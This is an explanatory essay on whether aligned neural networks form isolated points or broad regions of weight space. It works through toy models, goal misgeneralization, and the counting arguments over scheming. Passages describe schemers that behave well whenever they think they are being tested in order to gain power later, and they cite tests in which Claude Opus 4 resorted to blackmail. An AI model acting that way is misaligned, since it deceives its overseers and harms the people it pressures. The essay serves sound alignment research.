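# Are aligned solutions in neural network weight space isolated points or connected regions?

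## What it means for aligned solutions to be isolated or connected

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on a set of examples, and usually many different settings of the weights do equally well. AI safety researchers call a network aligned when it behaves as its developers intend, including on inputs the examples didn't cover. Only some of the settings that do equally well on the examples produce an aligned network. These aligned settings might be isolated points, a single connected region, or several separate regions whose networks work differently internally.

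We can't safely infer how easily training will find an aligned network from whether such networks are isolated points or form a broad region. Training might reliably reach an isolated point or miss a broad region, as a model with two weights shows.

### Weights, loss and runs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes, with a weight for the strength of each connection. Each point in weight space is one complete setting of those weights, and so one model. Weight space is a plane for a network with two weights and has billions of dimensions for a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot.

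The loss measures how far a network's outputs are from the desired outputs on the training data, and a loss of zero means a perfect fit. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

A run is one execution of training from start to finish. In every run, the weights start at random values and the program shuffles the examples. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices, and it can affect the result a good deal. In *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a small Turkish language model, three runs with different seeds on identical data produced models that failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials of the same behavioural test.

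Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and teaches the network to predict text from an enormous collection. Post-training starts from the point in weight space where pretraining stopped, and adjusts the weights using examples of good answers or a system of rewards and penalties. In this stage, developers do much of the work of shaping how the model behaves.

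The loss covers only the training data. Two networks with the same loss can differ completely in their out-of-distribution behaviour, meaning what they do on inputs unlike the training data. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a well-known example from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player's task is to collect a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, agents (networks that choose actions) often ran past it to the end of the level.

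### What counts as aligned, isolated and connected

A solution is a point in weight space with low loss on the training data. A solution is aligned if it also behaves as its developers intend, within a stated tolerance, on inputs beyond the training data. Let f(x) be the network's output on an input x, and g(x) the intended output. For a chosen set of inputs and a tolerance τ, the solution is aligned if f(x) and g(x) differ by at most τ for every x in the set. For text outputs, the tolerance has to apply to behavior, such as no more than one harmful answer in 10,000 requests.

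Nobody can write g as a formula for a chatbot; developers have only prose descriptions of what they want. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out the values and conduct that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and concede that a given model "could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views". A document like that doesn't define exactly which models are aligned, so any claim about the shape of the aligned set is a claim about the models that pass some test used in place of the intention.

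A point in a set is isolated if some small ball around it contains no other point of the set. A set is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path that stays inside the set. A set with no isolated points can still be disconnected, because it may consist of many separate pieces.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model receives two numbers, x1 and x2, and predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2. In every training example, x1 happens to equal x2, and the target is x1. The developers want the model to output x1, which corresponds to the point (1, 0) in weight space.

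If x1 and x2 both equal t, the model predicts (w1 + w2)·t where the target is t, so the squared error is (w1 + w2 − 1)²·t². The error is zero whenever w1 + w2 = 1, so the solutions form a straight line. The line contains the intended rule at (1, 0), the rule "output x2" at (0, 1), the average of the two at (0.5, 0.5), and odd solutions such as (7, −6). This is a simplified version of CoinRun, where x1 corresponds to the coin and x2 to the end of the level.

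A simple count of weights and equations would suggest a line. Suppose a network has n weights, varies smoothly with them, and trains on d examples, with n larger than d. Cooper (2018) proved in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that the network's zero-loss solutions, if any exist, generally form a surface of n − d dimensions. Here n is 2 and all the examples impose the same equation, which leaves one dimension. Cooper's theorem gives the surface's dimension but does not settle whether the surface is connected.

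Suppose we now test the model on the new input (1, 0). The intended output is 1, and the model outputs w1. If the output must be exactly 1, the only aligned solution is the point with weights (1, 0). With a tolerance of 0.1, w1 can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, and the aligned solutions form a segment of the line, from (0.9, 0.1) to (1.1, −0.1). Changing only the definition of an aligned solution therefore turns an isolated point into a connected set.

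Where on the line does training stop? Both weights multiply the same number t, so the slope of the loss is the same for each, and every step of gradient descent changes them by the same amount. The difference w1 − w2 never moves from its starting value. A run that starts at (a, b) must end where w1 + w2 = 1 and w1 − w2 = a − b, and adding these two equations gives

w1 = (1 + a − b)/2.

This is the point on the line closest to the start. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains that in any linear model with fewer examples than weights, gradient descent that fits the data also ends at the solution nearest its starting point, regardless of the step size or how the examples are batched.

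A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and on the new input it outputs 0.5 instead of 1. A run ends in the aligned segment only if a − b is between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a and b are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The final w1 then follows a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation of about 0.35, so about 8% of seeds give an aligned model, with w1 between 0.9 and 1.1. Every run reaches zero training loss, so the loss can't be used to identify the aligned ones.

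Adding any training example in which x1 differs from x2 leaves only one solution. For example, if the input (2, 1) has target 2, the model must satisfy 2·w1 + w2 = 2 as well as w1 + w2 = 1, and only (1, 0) does both. The loss becomes a bowl with a single lowest point, and gradient descent with suitably small steps reaches it from any start, so every seed now gives the intended rule.

Results from real networks are less consistent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) includes a replication of CoinRun in which scattering the coin over the last 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. In a maze experiment in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents had to reach a piece of cheese that was usually in the corner, but the training mix included some mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Agents trained on mazes drawn at random from this mix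 still scored low when the cheese could be anywhere, though methods that actively sought out informative mazes helped in some cases. The two-weight model suggests one possible reason. The push along the line towards (1, 0) is proportional to the share of informative examples in the data, so when these are rare, a run of ordinary length may stop well short of that point.

### Why strictly isolated points disappear

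The effect of the 0.1 tolerance is quite general. In most networks the output on a given input varies continuously with the weights, so a small enough change in the weights changes the output by as little as we like. Suppose an aligned solution's errors stay strictly below the tolerance and its training loss is strictly below the threshold for low loss. Small enough changes to the weights keep both below their limits, so all the points in some ball around the solution are also aligned solutions, and it is not isolated.

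How big is the ball? Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, give a guarantee for a common simple kind of network with d layers. Measure each layer by its norm, the most it can stretch a signal, and change each layer by at most 1/d of that norm. The output then moves by no more than

e · B · (product of the layers' norms) · (sum of the layers' fractional changes),

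where e is about 2.718 and B is the length of the largest input. This guarantees some positive radius, but the radius can be minute, because the norms multiply. Ten layers that can each double a signal contribute a factor of 1,024. So the continuity argument gets rid of isolated points in the strict sense and leaves room for regions so small that the difference hardly matters in practice.

The size of the aligned segment also depends on B. In the two-weight model, a solution's error is (w1 − 1)·(x1 − x2). With w1 = 1.01, the error is a harmless 0.01 on the input (1, 0) but 10 on (1000, 0). If the test covers inputs whose two numbers differ by as much as 10, the aligned segment shrinks to values of w1 between 0.99 and 1.01, and only about 0.8% of seeds end up in it. If the test covers every pair of numbers, the segment shrinks to the isolated point (1, 0). A language model never quite reaches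 that extreme, because it reads a limited stretch of text from a fixed vocabulary and so has a finite number of possible inputs, though still far too many to check.

Continuity also breaks where a network uses a smooth score to make a discrete choice. A language model scores each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and, in its simplest mode of use, outputs the one with the highest score. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the weights can change which one it outputs. Something similar can happen inside a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each input to a few of its many sub-networks. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) points out that the routing is discontinuous in the weights that control it, so near a tie, almost identical weights can activate different sub-networks.

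Small disturbances grow over a long chain of such choices. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same language models in two number formats that round slightly differently, which disturbs the computation far less than any retraining would. Depending on the model and the task, 49–100% of prompts produced different text. Near-ties between the top two scores triggered the divergence. For one small model on 100 maths problems, the median gap between those scores was about 0.00001 where the texts diverged, against 5.9 in matched cases where they agreed. After the first different token, each run is continuing a different text, and the two drift further apart. An agent that takes thousands of actions makes thousands of these choices, and the smallest gap among them limits how much its weights can change without altering its exact behaviour.

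How much this damages the continuity argument depends on what the tolerance measures. If "aligned" meant producing one exact text, near-ties would defeat the argument. A tolerance on outcomes restores much of the continuity, but not all of it. On a programming benchmark, Du and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion weights wrote identical text in the two formats for only 26.2% of tasks, but the two programs had the same pass-or-fail result for 97.6%. On maths problems, a model of the same family and size switched between a right and a wrong final answer for 19% of problems.

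### Size, number of pieces and reachability

Strict isolation is mostly ruled out, so the remaining questions are how large the aligned set is, how many connected pieces it has, and how often training reaches it. We can infer very little about one from the answer to another.

A natural measure of the set's size is the share of weight space it takes up under a stated probability distribution, since a share of an infinite space is undefined without one. A set can be connected and still tiny by this measure. Suppose we put ten copies of the two-weight model side by side, each with its own pair of inputs, and require all ten to be aligned. The aligned solutions still form one connected piece, a ten-dimensional box, but random starts lead there with a probability of 0.084 to the tenth power, about two in a hundred billion.

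The number of pieces can also overstate how much solutions differ. Suppose a model with weights u and v outputs u·v·x, and the target is x. Its solutions satisfy u·v = 1, which is a curve with two branches, one through (1, 1) and the other through (−1, −1). Any path between the branches passes through a point where u or v is zero, and there the model outputs 0 for every input. The solutions therefore form two disconnected pieces, even though they all compute the same function.

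Larger networks have a lot of this redundancy, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections doesn't change the output. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that are just wide enough to fit their data and have only one perfect fit, not counting such swaps. The zero-loss solutions in these networks are isolated points, and a network with a single hidden layer of four neurons has 24 of them. Adding one neuron to each layer joins all the points into a single connected set.

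A connected set of solutions can contain networks with different mechanisms. A network's mechanism is the internal computation that produces its answers, including which input features it relies on. Along the line w1 + w2 = 1, the mechanism shifts from relying on x1 to relying on x2, and the loss never rises. The whole line is one basin, a region where the loss stays low with no barrier (a rise in loss on the straight line between two solutions). Only experiments can settle whether separately trained networks of realistic size are linked by low-loss paths, which are continuous routes through weight space on which the loss stays low.

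Reachability depends on the training procedure as much as on the target. If the starting weights in the two-weight model are drawn with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, fewer than one run in a hundred million ends in the aligned segment, although the segment itself is unchanged. With the additional example in which x1 differs from x2, the only zero-loss solution is an isolated point, yet every run finds it. Connected solutions can also be hard to reach. When Şimşek and colleagues trained networks of five neurons to imitate a network of four, only some of 50 random starts reached a perfect fit, whereas networks of 45 neurons reached one consistently.

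The binary perceptron, a single artificial neuron whose weights can only be +1 or −1, gives the most striking example of the difference between counting solutions and reaching them. Because the weights cannot vary continuously, isolated solutions are possible here. A solution is a setting of the weights for which the neuron's weighted sum clears a threshold on every training example. The distance between two settings is the number of weights on which they differ. Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, call a solution h-isolated if no other solution lies within distance h. Earlier proofs had shown that, for random examples, almost all solutions are so isolated that the nearest other solution differs in a fixed fraction of all the weights.

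Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved in *Binary perceptron* that when there are few examples per weight, a rare, well-connected cluster of solutions also spans nearly the whole space, and that an efficient algorithm finds solutions in such a cluster. From the count alone, one would have expected an algorithm to find an isolated solution or none. For any online algorithm, which fixes the weights one after another and never revises them, Li and Schoenbach showed that the probability of finding an isolated solution tends to zero as the number of weights grows.

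The theorem undermines the step from "nearly all solutions are like this" to "training will find one like this", whether the solutions being counted are misaligned or well-behaved. It does not apply to ordinary networks, because their weights are continuous and gradient descent is not an online algorithm in this sense.

One view of real networks is that such a small share of those that fit the training data behave as intended beyond it that training will miss them unless something steers it towards them. A more hopeful view is that training favours large regions of weight space and that well-behaved networks fill such a region. Others hold that the same training reaches different kinds of solution from one run to the next, because the training data and test scores don't determine which of several differently behaving networks will result (underspecification).

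## The view that aligned networks are a very small target

People who hold this view start from how much an AI system would have to get right. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, which might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind seeks the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it has done either. Yudkowsky thinks each mind would create a nearly worthless future, even though it lacks only one part of human values. He accepts that some omissions would do less damage.

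Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on an AI alignment reference site, illustrates this with numbers. Suppose an exact description of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. An AI that has learned 950 of them may achieve 0% of the possible value, rather than the 95% we might have hoped for. The training examples may also never cover the distinctions that the last 50 bytes encode. Fifty bytes are 400 bits, so about 10^120 complete descriptions would then fit the examples equally well, and only one would be exactly right.

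These descriptions are of goals, while our question is about weights. The two-weight model shows roughly how the two are related, since its aligned segment shrank as the test covered more extreme inputs. A powerful AI that reshapes the world would keep encountering situations far from its training data. If Yudkowsky is right about fragility, an aligned network has to stay within the tolerance in all of those situations, and few networks will.

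In *AGI Ruin* (2022), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky gives a reason why training might not find the few aligned networks. If a network has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail, the loss rises and gradient descent corrects the belief. A goal that matches the intended one on every training case but differs elsewhere never raises the loss, so gradient descent doesn't correct it. He therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new conditions better than its good behaviour does.

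Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeat the point in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one of the supplement's answers to readers, they write that an AI trained to paint a barn red might have acquired a taste for bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives an example closer to a real chatbot, in which the AI's training data don't clearly separate helping people from getting them to say it helped. This is the two-weight model again, with real help as x1 and approval as x2.

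Their main evidence is evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction but produced people who mostly don't try to have as many children as possible. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very likely grow up to condemn it too. This weakens the analogy with evolution but doesn't solve the problem of ambiguous data, because fine control over the weights doesn't help choose between two settings with the same loss.

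### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) spelled out the reasoning for one kind of misaligned AI, the schemer. He defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

Carlsmith points out that a small target isn't a problem in itself. Factories build cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a car. We need a reason to think that training selects too weakly before we expect it to miss the target. The counting argument is supposed to provide that reason because it is restricted to networks that already score well.

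Suppose training rewards an AI for collecting gold coins. An AI that isn't scheming might score well because it wants the coins, or something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want practically anything in the long run, as long as it has worked out that collecting coins now will help it get that thing later. The strict counting argument then runs:

1. To score well without scheming, an AI needs a fairly specific goal.
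2. A schemer can score well with any of a huge variety of long-term goals.
3. High-scoring schemers therefore outnumber high-scoring non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Premise 2 holds only if scheming is a good way to pursue long-term goals, which Carlsmith doubts in many cases. The non-schemers in premise 1 include AIs that are misaligned in other ways, so aligned AIs would be even rarer than non-schemers.

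Carlsmith doesn't endorse the last step, because it treats gradient descent as equally likely to pick any of the high-scoring networks. In his example, there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidates by removing schemers, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a very large run might take more than a million. If a schemer and an aligned network have exactly the same loss, something other than loss has to make gradient descent favour one of them. Carlsmith's main candidate is the extra reasoning a schemer has to do, which uses computation that could have improved its score.

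The version that moves him is the hazy counting argument:

1. There seem to be lots of ways for a network to become a schemer and still score well.
2. Unless we have a strong additional reason to think training won't select one, we should take the possibility seriously.

He admits that this is "unprincipled and informal". Overall, he put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed AI that is somewhat above human level, understands its own situation, and was trained with the standard methods of the time.

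### The same count predicts that networks can't generalise

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answers with a parallel argument about overfitting, in which a network fits its training data but fails on new data. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything on inputs it hasn't seen. By this reasoning, overfitting networks outnumber those that generalise, so we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

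Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 choices for each number, which makes 100 million problems, and 19,999 possible sums. There are therefore 19,999^100,000,000 functions that assign one of these sums to each problem, a number with about 430 million digits. The training data contained 992 problems, and about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 of the functions answer all of them correctly.

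A function picked at random from those that fit the 992 training addition problems has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any given unseen problem right, and the chance that it gets more than half of them right is below one in 10^184,000,000. Yet real networks trained on the 992 problems learned to solve unseen ones. The count also implies that wider networks should generalise worse, because they can compute more functions, but Belrose and Pope report that they usually generalise better. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that overfit this badly, so an inability to overfit doesn't explain why networks usually generalise.

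So gradient descent is nothing like drawing at random from the functions that fit the data. This refutes the strict argument if it relies on counting functions. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had made counting arguments himself, objected in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that functions were the wrong thing to count. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. Only one line passes through them, but there are endless ways to memorise them, so counting functions seems to favour memorising. But Hubinger noted that many different programs compute the same line, including the shortest one with any amount of useless text added.

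As a made-up example, suppose a program is any string of one million bytes. A lookup table for the training data takes 500,000 bytes, which leaves 4 million bits that can be anything. A general rule takes 1,000 bytes and leaves nearly 8 million bits free. Programs containing the general rule therefore outnumber programs containing that table by a factor of about 2^3,992,000, so by this count we should have expected generalisation.

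The repair has a price for the defenders, who now need to show that schemers are numerous among programs or weight settings. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argues that a valid version would have to estimate what volume of weight space leads to scheming, which is far harder than listing goals. He reports that Hubinger agrees nobody understands weight space well enough to do this. (Measurements of local volume, the share of weight space around a given network that behaves like it, are a start.)

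Counting programs also favours short descriptions, and the shortest goal may not be a good one. Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay observed that a program which takes its goal from whatever happens to be in memory is shorter than one that spells out helpfulness, and that almost everything it might find there would be a bad goal. A sceptic in the same thread asked what the counting added if simplicity decided the matter. The question seems fair, because the argument is now about which kinds of network are simple for gradient descent, and nobody can settle that by imagining long lists of goals.

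### How far good test scores reach

The overfitting parallel has its own weakness, because a high score on new examples of the same kind shows that a network hasn't memorised its training examples, but not which of two goals it learned if both earn that score. The unseen addition problems came from the same set of 100 million as the training problems. Similarly, a CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level does well on new levels if the coin is still at the end, so its score doesn't show whether it learned to reach the coin or the end of the level.

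Belrose and Pope do offer evidence for a stronger claim. They cite work by John Miller and colleagues as finding that training performance predicts test performance well, even when the test data look fairly different. A commenter on the essay replied that Miller's main plot seems to compare scores on two test sets, one ordinary and one altered, so training scores might predict test scores less well than Belrose and Pope suggest. Even if the finding holds, testing image classifiers on new photographs is very different from giving an AI the chance to seize power.

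Belrose and Pope also write that training only has to produce systems that behave well "in all scenarios they are likely to encounter". Readers objected to this too, because training puts pressure on behaviour in the scenarios that occur in training, which differ from those the systems are likely to encounter later. Low birth rates in rich countries are a similar case for evolution, which selected humans for reproduction in earlier environments.

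Other critics pointed to the effort it takes to get networks to generalise well. Machine-learning researchers expected overfitting for decades, ran into it often, and worked out how to avoid it. When a network generalises badly, its developers guess what was missing from the data, add it and train again. A network that generalises well is partly the product of this process, so its success is weak evidence that the first attempt at something new will go well. The process still works for ordinary misbehaviour, because developers can see the failure. But a scheming model would behave well whenever it thought someone was testing it, so developers would see no failure to correct.

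CoinRun gives the sceptics a good case. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted that placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix the agents' behaviour. A vast number of peculiar rules would also have fitted that mixture of levels, but the agents learned to go for the coin. This suggests that a little informative data can rule out far more networks than a count of the rules that fit it would imply.

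### Why a count needs a probability distribution

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. They argue that the rule works for the faces of a die because people make dice to land on each face equally often. It fails for the angle at which a die comes to rest, since dice almost never stop on a corner. It would also give every event a probability of 50% if we divided the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't".

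Bertrand's paradox, which they cite, is a precise example of the difficulty. It concerns the probability that a randomly drawn chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. A chord is a straight line joining two points on the circle.

One method is to pick both ends of the chord at random. We can turn the triangle so that a corner sits at the first end. The chord is then longer than a side if its other end falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.

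We could instead pick a random radius, pick a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in the inner half of the radius, which has probability 1/2.

Or we could pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. This time the chord is long enough if the point falls within a smaller circle of half the radius. The smaller circle has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

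Each method's geometry is correct, but each treats different outcomes as equally likely, so the question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. Asking what share of high-scoring networks is aligned likewise requires specifying how the networks are chosen. Generalisation is extremely unlikely if functions are chosen uniformly, but normal if programs are. In the two-weight model, narrowing the spread of the starting weights was enough to make aligned runs extremely rare. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that his "count" stands in for a proper measure, a rule that assigns a size to each set of goals.

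Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that we still have to reason somehow when we know very little. Suppose Bob went out to eat in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing his tastes, most of us would put a lot of probability on Chinese. If we then learn that Bob once played golf in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, that tells us he likes golf, but it's unclear why it should change our guess about dinner. Carlsmith likewise thinks it would have been reasonable to worry about overfitting before anyone had run the experiments.

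The reply defends the hazy argument as a way to reason from ignorance, so the argument gets weaker as we learn more. If we learn that Bob loves Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters to our guess about where he will eat. Carlsmith agrees, and says he would be more interested in good evidence about what gradient descent favours than in the philosophy of indifference. But he thinks it matters which property that evidence is about. If training favours networks that do the same sort of thing in training and afterwards, a schemer arguably qualifies, because it pursues its own goal throughout.

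### Whether a goal is a separate part of a network

The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests rescuing the principle of indifference by applying it only to variables that explain other variables. If a network had a "goal slot", a distinct component whose contents directed everything else, we might be entitled to spread our probabilities evenly over its possible contents, but not over the resulting behaviour. The parallel with overfitting would then no longer hold, because overfitting concerns behaviour.

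Belrose and Pope deny that trained networks are built like this. They think a network learns a collection of responses to different contexts, and that people later label the pattern a "goal". They note that training a whole network for its task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules. A network with an all-purpose slot for goals would have to store information that matters only for goals it doesn't have.

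Belrose and Pope argue that even an explicit objective inside a system might not govern it. In a hospital planner, for example, a language model might propose many plans for an operation, and a second network might pick the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough proposals, the planner would choose odd plans that exploit errors in the second network, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. Belrose and Pope see no reason why it would plot to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery.

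Carlsmith finds this too dismissive of goals as people have them. Someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there and know the flight would get them there. An AI that reasoned about its aims that flexibly would have goals in a fairly strong sense, whatever its weights looked like. A commenter on the essay made a related point about chess. We could describe a chess program by listing its moves position by position, but "it's trying to win" is much shorter and also predicts its moves in positions we haven't listed.

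The dispute matters more for scheming than for the size of the target. Whether a solution is aligned depends only on its outputs, so a network made entirely of habits can still be misaligned if it behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. But Premise 2 of the strict argument, that almost any goal can lead to good behaviour in training, holds only if something in the network works out which behaviour serves the goal. Without such a planner, schemers lose their advantage in numbers. Carlsmith accepts that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis for AIs with goals only in a thin sense, and his report allows that a model's goals may be "a tangled kludge of local heuristics".

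Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting can't support that estimate by itself, because refuting an argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. They also need their claims about which functions gradient descent tends to find, for instance that it favours functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change.

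### Starting from a tiny prior chance

In a 2026 forum exchange, a critic used Bertrand's paradox against counting arguments, and a defender set out a version that gives training an explicit role. In this version, a few of the possible weight settings of a gigantic network would make it superintelligent, and a tiny fraction of those would make it friendly to people. For illustration, the defender put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one in 10^9999.

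Developers don't pick weights at random, though. The defender guessed that starting from a model pretrained on human text could leave the odds anywhere from hopeless to ten to one in favour, for an overall chance of about 20%, and that post-training might raise this to about 50%. These guesses imply that pretraining multiplies the odds by more than 10^9998 and post-training multiplies them by 4. The defender could have started from a chance of one in a million and reached the same 20%, and acknowledged that almost all the work lies in figuring out how the details of training change the starting distribution.

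The critic replied that of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse, very few would produce an animal with legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The critic argued that we don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that produces friendliness in the same way. Both sides eventually agreed that counting networks provides some evidence, but that knowledge of the training process should outweigh it.

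The revised argument fits on one line. Among networks with low training loss,

odds of an aligned result = (share aligned ÷ share misaligned) × (pull towards aligned ÷ pull towards misaligned).

Each group's share is measured under a stated distribution, such as random weights. The pull towards a group is the probability that training ends in it, divided by its share. The strict counting argument makes the ratio of aligned to misaligned shares tiny and assumes the ratio of their pulls is 1. The addition network shows that the ratio of pulls can be enormous when the shares are of functions and the goal is ordinary generalisation. Nobody has measured this ratio for alignment in an AI as capable as the ones Yudkowsky worries about.

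Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Barnett and colleagues about how much today's mostly well-behaved chatbots reveal about the size of the target. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that really wants to help and one with stranger drives would both act helpfully in typical cases, so we have to look at unusual ones. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare, and human rather than alien. They compare suspicion of helpful AIs to thinking that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies may be planning to poison the office, because most possible motives for sharing cookies aren't generous.

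The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because we trust the coworker after long experience with people, and we have no such experience with superintelligent AI. Their complaint that the theory can't be tested is harder to dismiss. Anyone who treats bad behaviour in unusual cases as evidence for strange drives must also treat good behaviour in such cases as evidence against them.

The small-target view is still right that low training loss can't by itself make an aligned network likelier than a misaligned one with the same loss. Anyone who expects alignment therefore has to name something else that favours it. Training examples that distinguish the intended goal from alternatives can do this, as the scattered coins did. The small-target view is strongest where developers can't safely create such examples. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* stresses that nobody can train an AI by letting it try to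 take over and then penalising it for succeeding. How an AI behaves when it could take over therefore depends on how it generalises from safer situations, and so on which solutions gradient descent tends to find.

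## The view that training favours a large region of well-behaved networks

The more hopeful view builds on the volume hypothesis, a proposed explanation of why neural networks usually generalise. The hypothesis is that low-loss networks that generalise well fill far more of weight space than those that generalise badly, so training usually finds one that generalises well. If networks that behave as their developers intend also filled most of the low-loss space, training would be likely to find one of them.

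Good networks may take up more room because they compute simple functions. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and a simple function leaves more of the weights free to vary, just as the short program in the previous section left more bytes free. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews evidence that randomly drawn networks compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. A function's probability seems to fall roughly exponentially as its complexity grows. Pakman and colleagues therefore treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of this bias towards simplicity.

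Small differences in width become huge differences in volume when a network has many weights. If one region is 10% wider than another in every direction of a 270,000-dimensional space, its volume is larger by a factor of 1.1^270,000, or about 10^11,176.

### Does training sample by volume?

In its strong form, the hypothesis is that training draws networks from a Bayesian posterior. The probability density of ending at weights w would be proportional to

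ρ(w) · exp(−L(w)),

where ρ is the distribution of starting weights and L is the loss. Among networks with equal loss, a kind of network would be likely only to the extent that it fills a lot of weight space under ρ.

The two-weight model happens to behave this way. If we draw both weights from the same normal distribution as before and keep only the pairs that add up to almost exactly 1, these pairs are spread along the line just as the results of gradient descent were. Training therefore reached each part of the line as often as random sampling does, but only 8% of runs produced an aligned model.

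Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think the strong form is probably false for real networks. A known training method with carefully chosen noise would eventually sample from the posterior, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary gradient descent also distorts the distribution within a basin, because it moves much faster along steep directions than along flat ones.

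Suppose the loss near a solution is ½(x² + 100y²). Bayesian sampling, in proportion to exp(−L), would make the spread of y a tenth of the spread of x. Gradient descent in very small steps shrinks x in proportion to e^−t and y to e^−100t, where t is training time. If the two spreads start out equal, then by t = 1 the spread of y is smaller than that of x by a factor of e^99, or about 10^43. Random noise of equal strength in every direction would eventually produce the Bayesian ratio, but the noise in real training is stronger in the steep directions.

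Scherlis and Belrose prefer a weaker form of the hypothesis that compares only whole basins. They use "basin" here to mean the entire area from which training leads to a given low-loss region. In this form, the chance that training ends in a basin is proportional to the basin's size, but training may favour some solutions over others within it. Without noise this is almost true by definition, since each starting point leads to one end point. The hypothesis becomes informative if the size of a low-loss region, which researchers can try to measure, roughly predicts the size of its basin.

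They also write the odds of ending in region A rather than region B as a ratio of volumes times a ratio of average densities. These correspond to the shares and pulls in the earlier odds formula. The density at a point is how often training ends there relative to how often a random start lands there. A modest version of the volume hypothesis is that the volume ratio affects these odds more than the density ratio does, even at the end of training.

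### Measuring local volume

The local volume of a trained network is the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would land in the region around it where behaviour stays nearly the same. Scherlis and Belrose measure changes in behaviour by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two networks assign to each possible output. They usually allow an average divergence of 0.01 nats, or about 0.014 bits.

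Their estimator, which they adapted from earlier work, starts at the trained weights and picks a random direction. It searches along that direction for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit, then does the same for other directions. For a network with n weights, the ordinary volume of the region is

volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 × average of r^n.

This volume can be infinite. In a dataset of handwritten digits, for instance, some pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them can take any value without affecting the output. Scherlis and Belrose therefore replace r^n with a calculation that counts each point on the line in proportion to its probability under the starting distribution.

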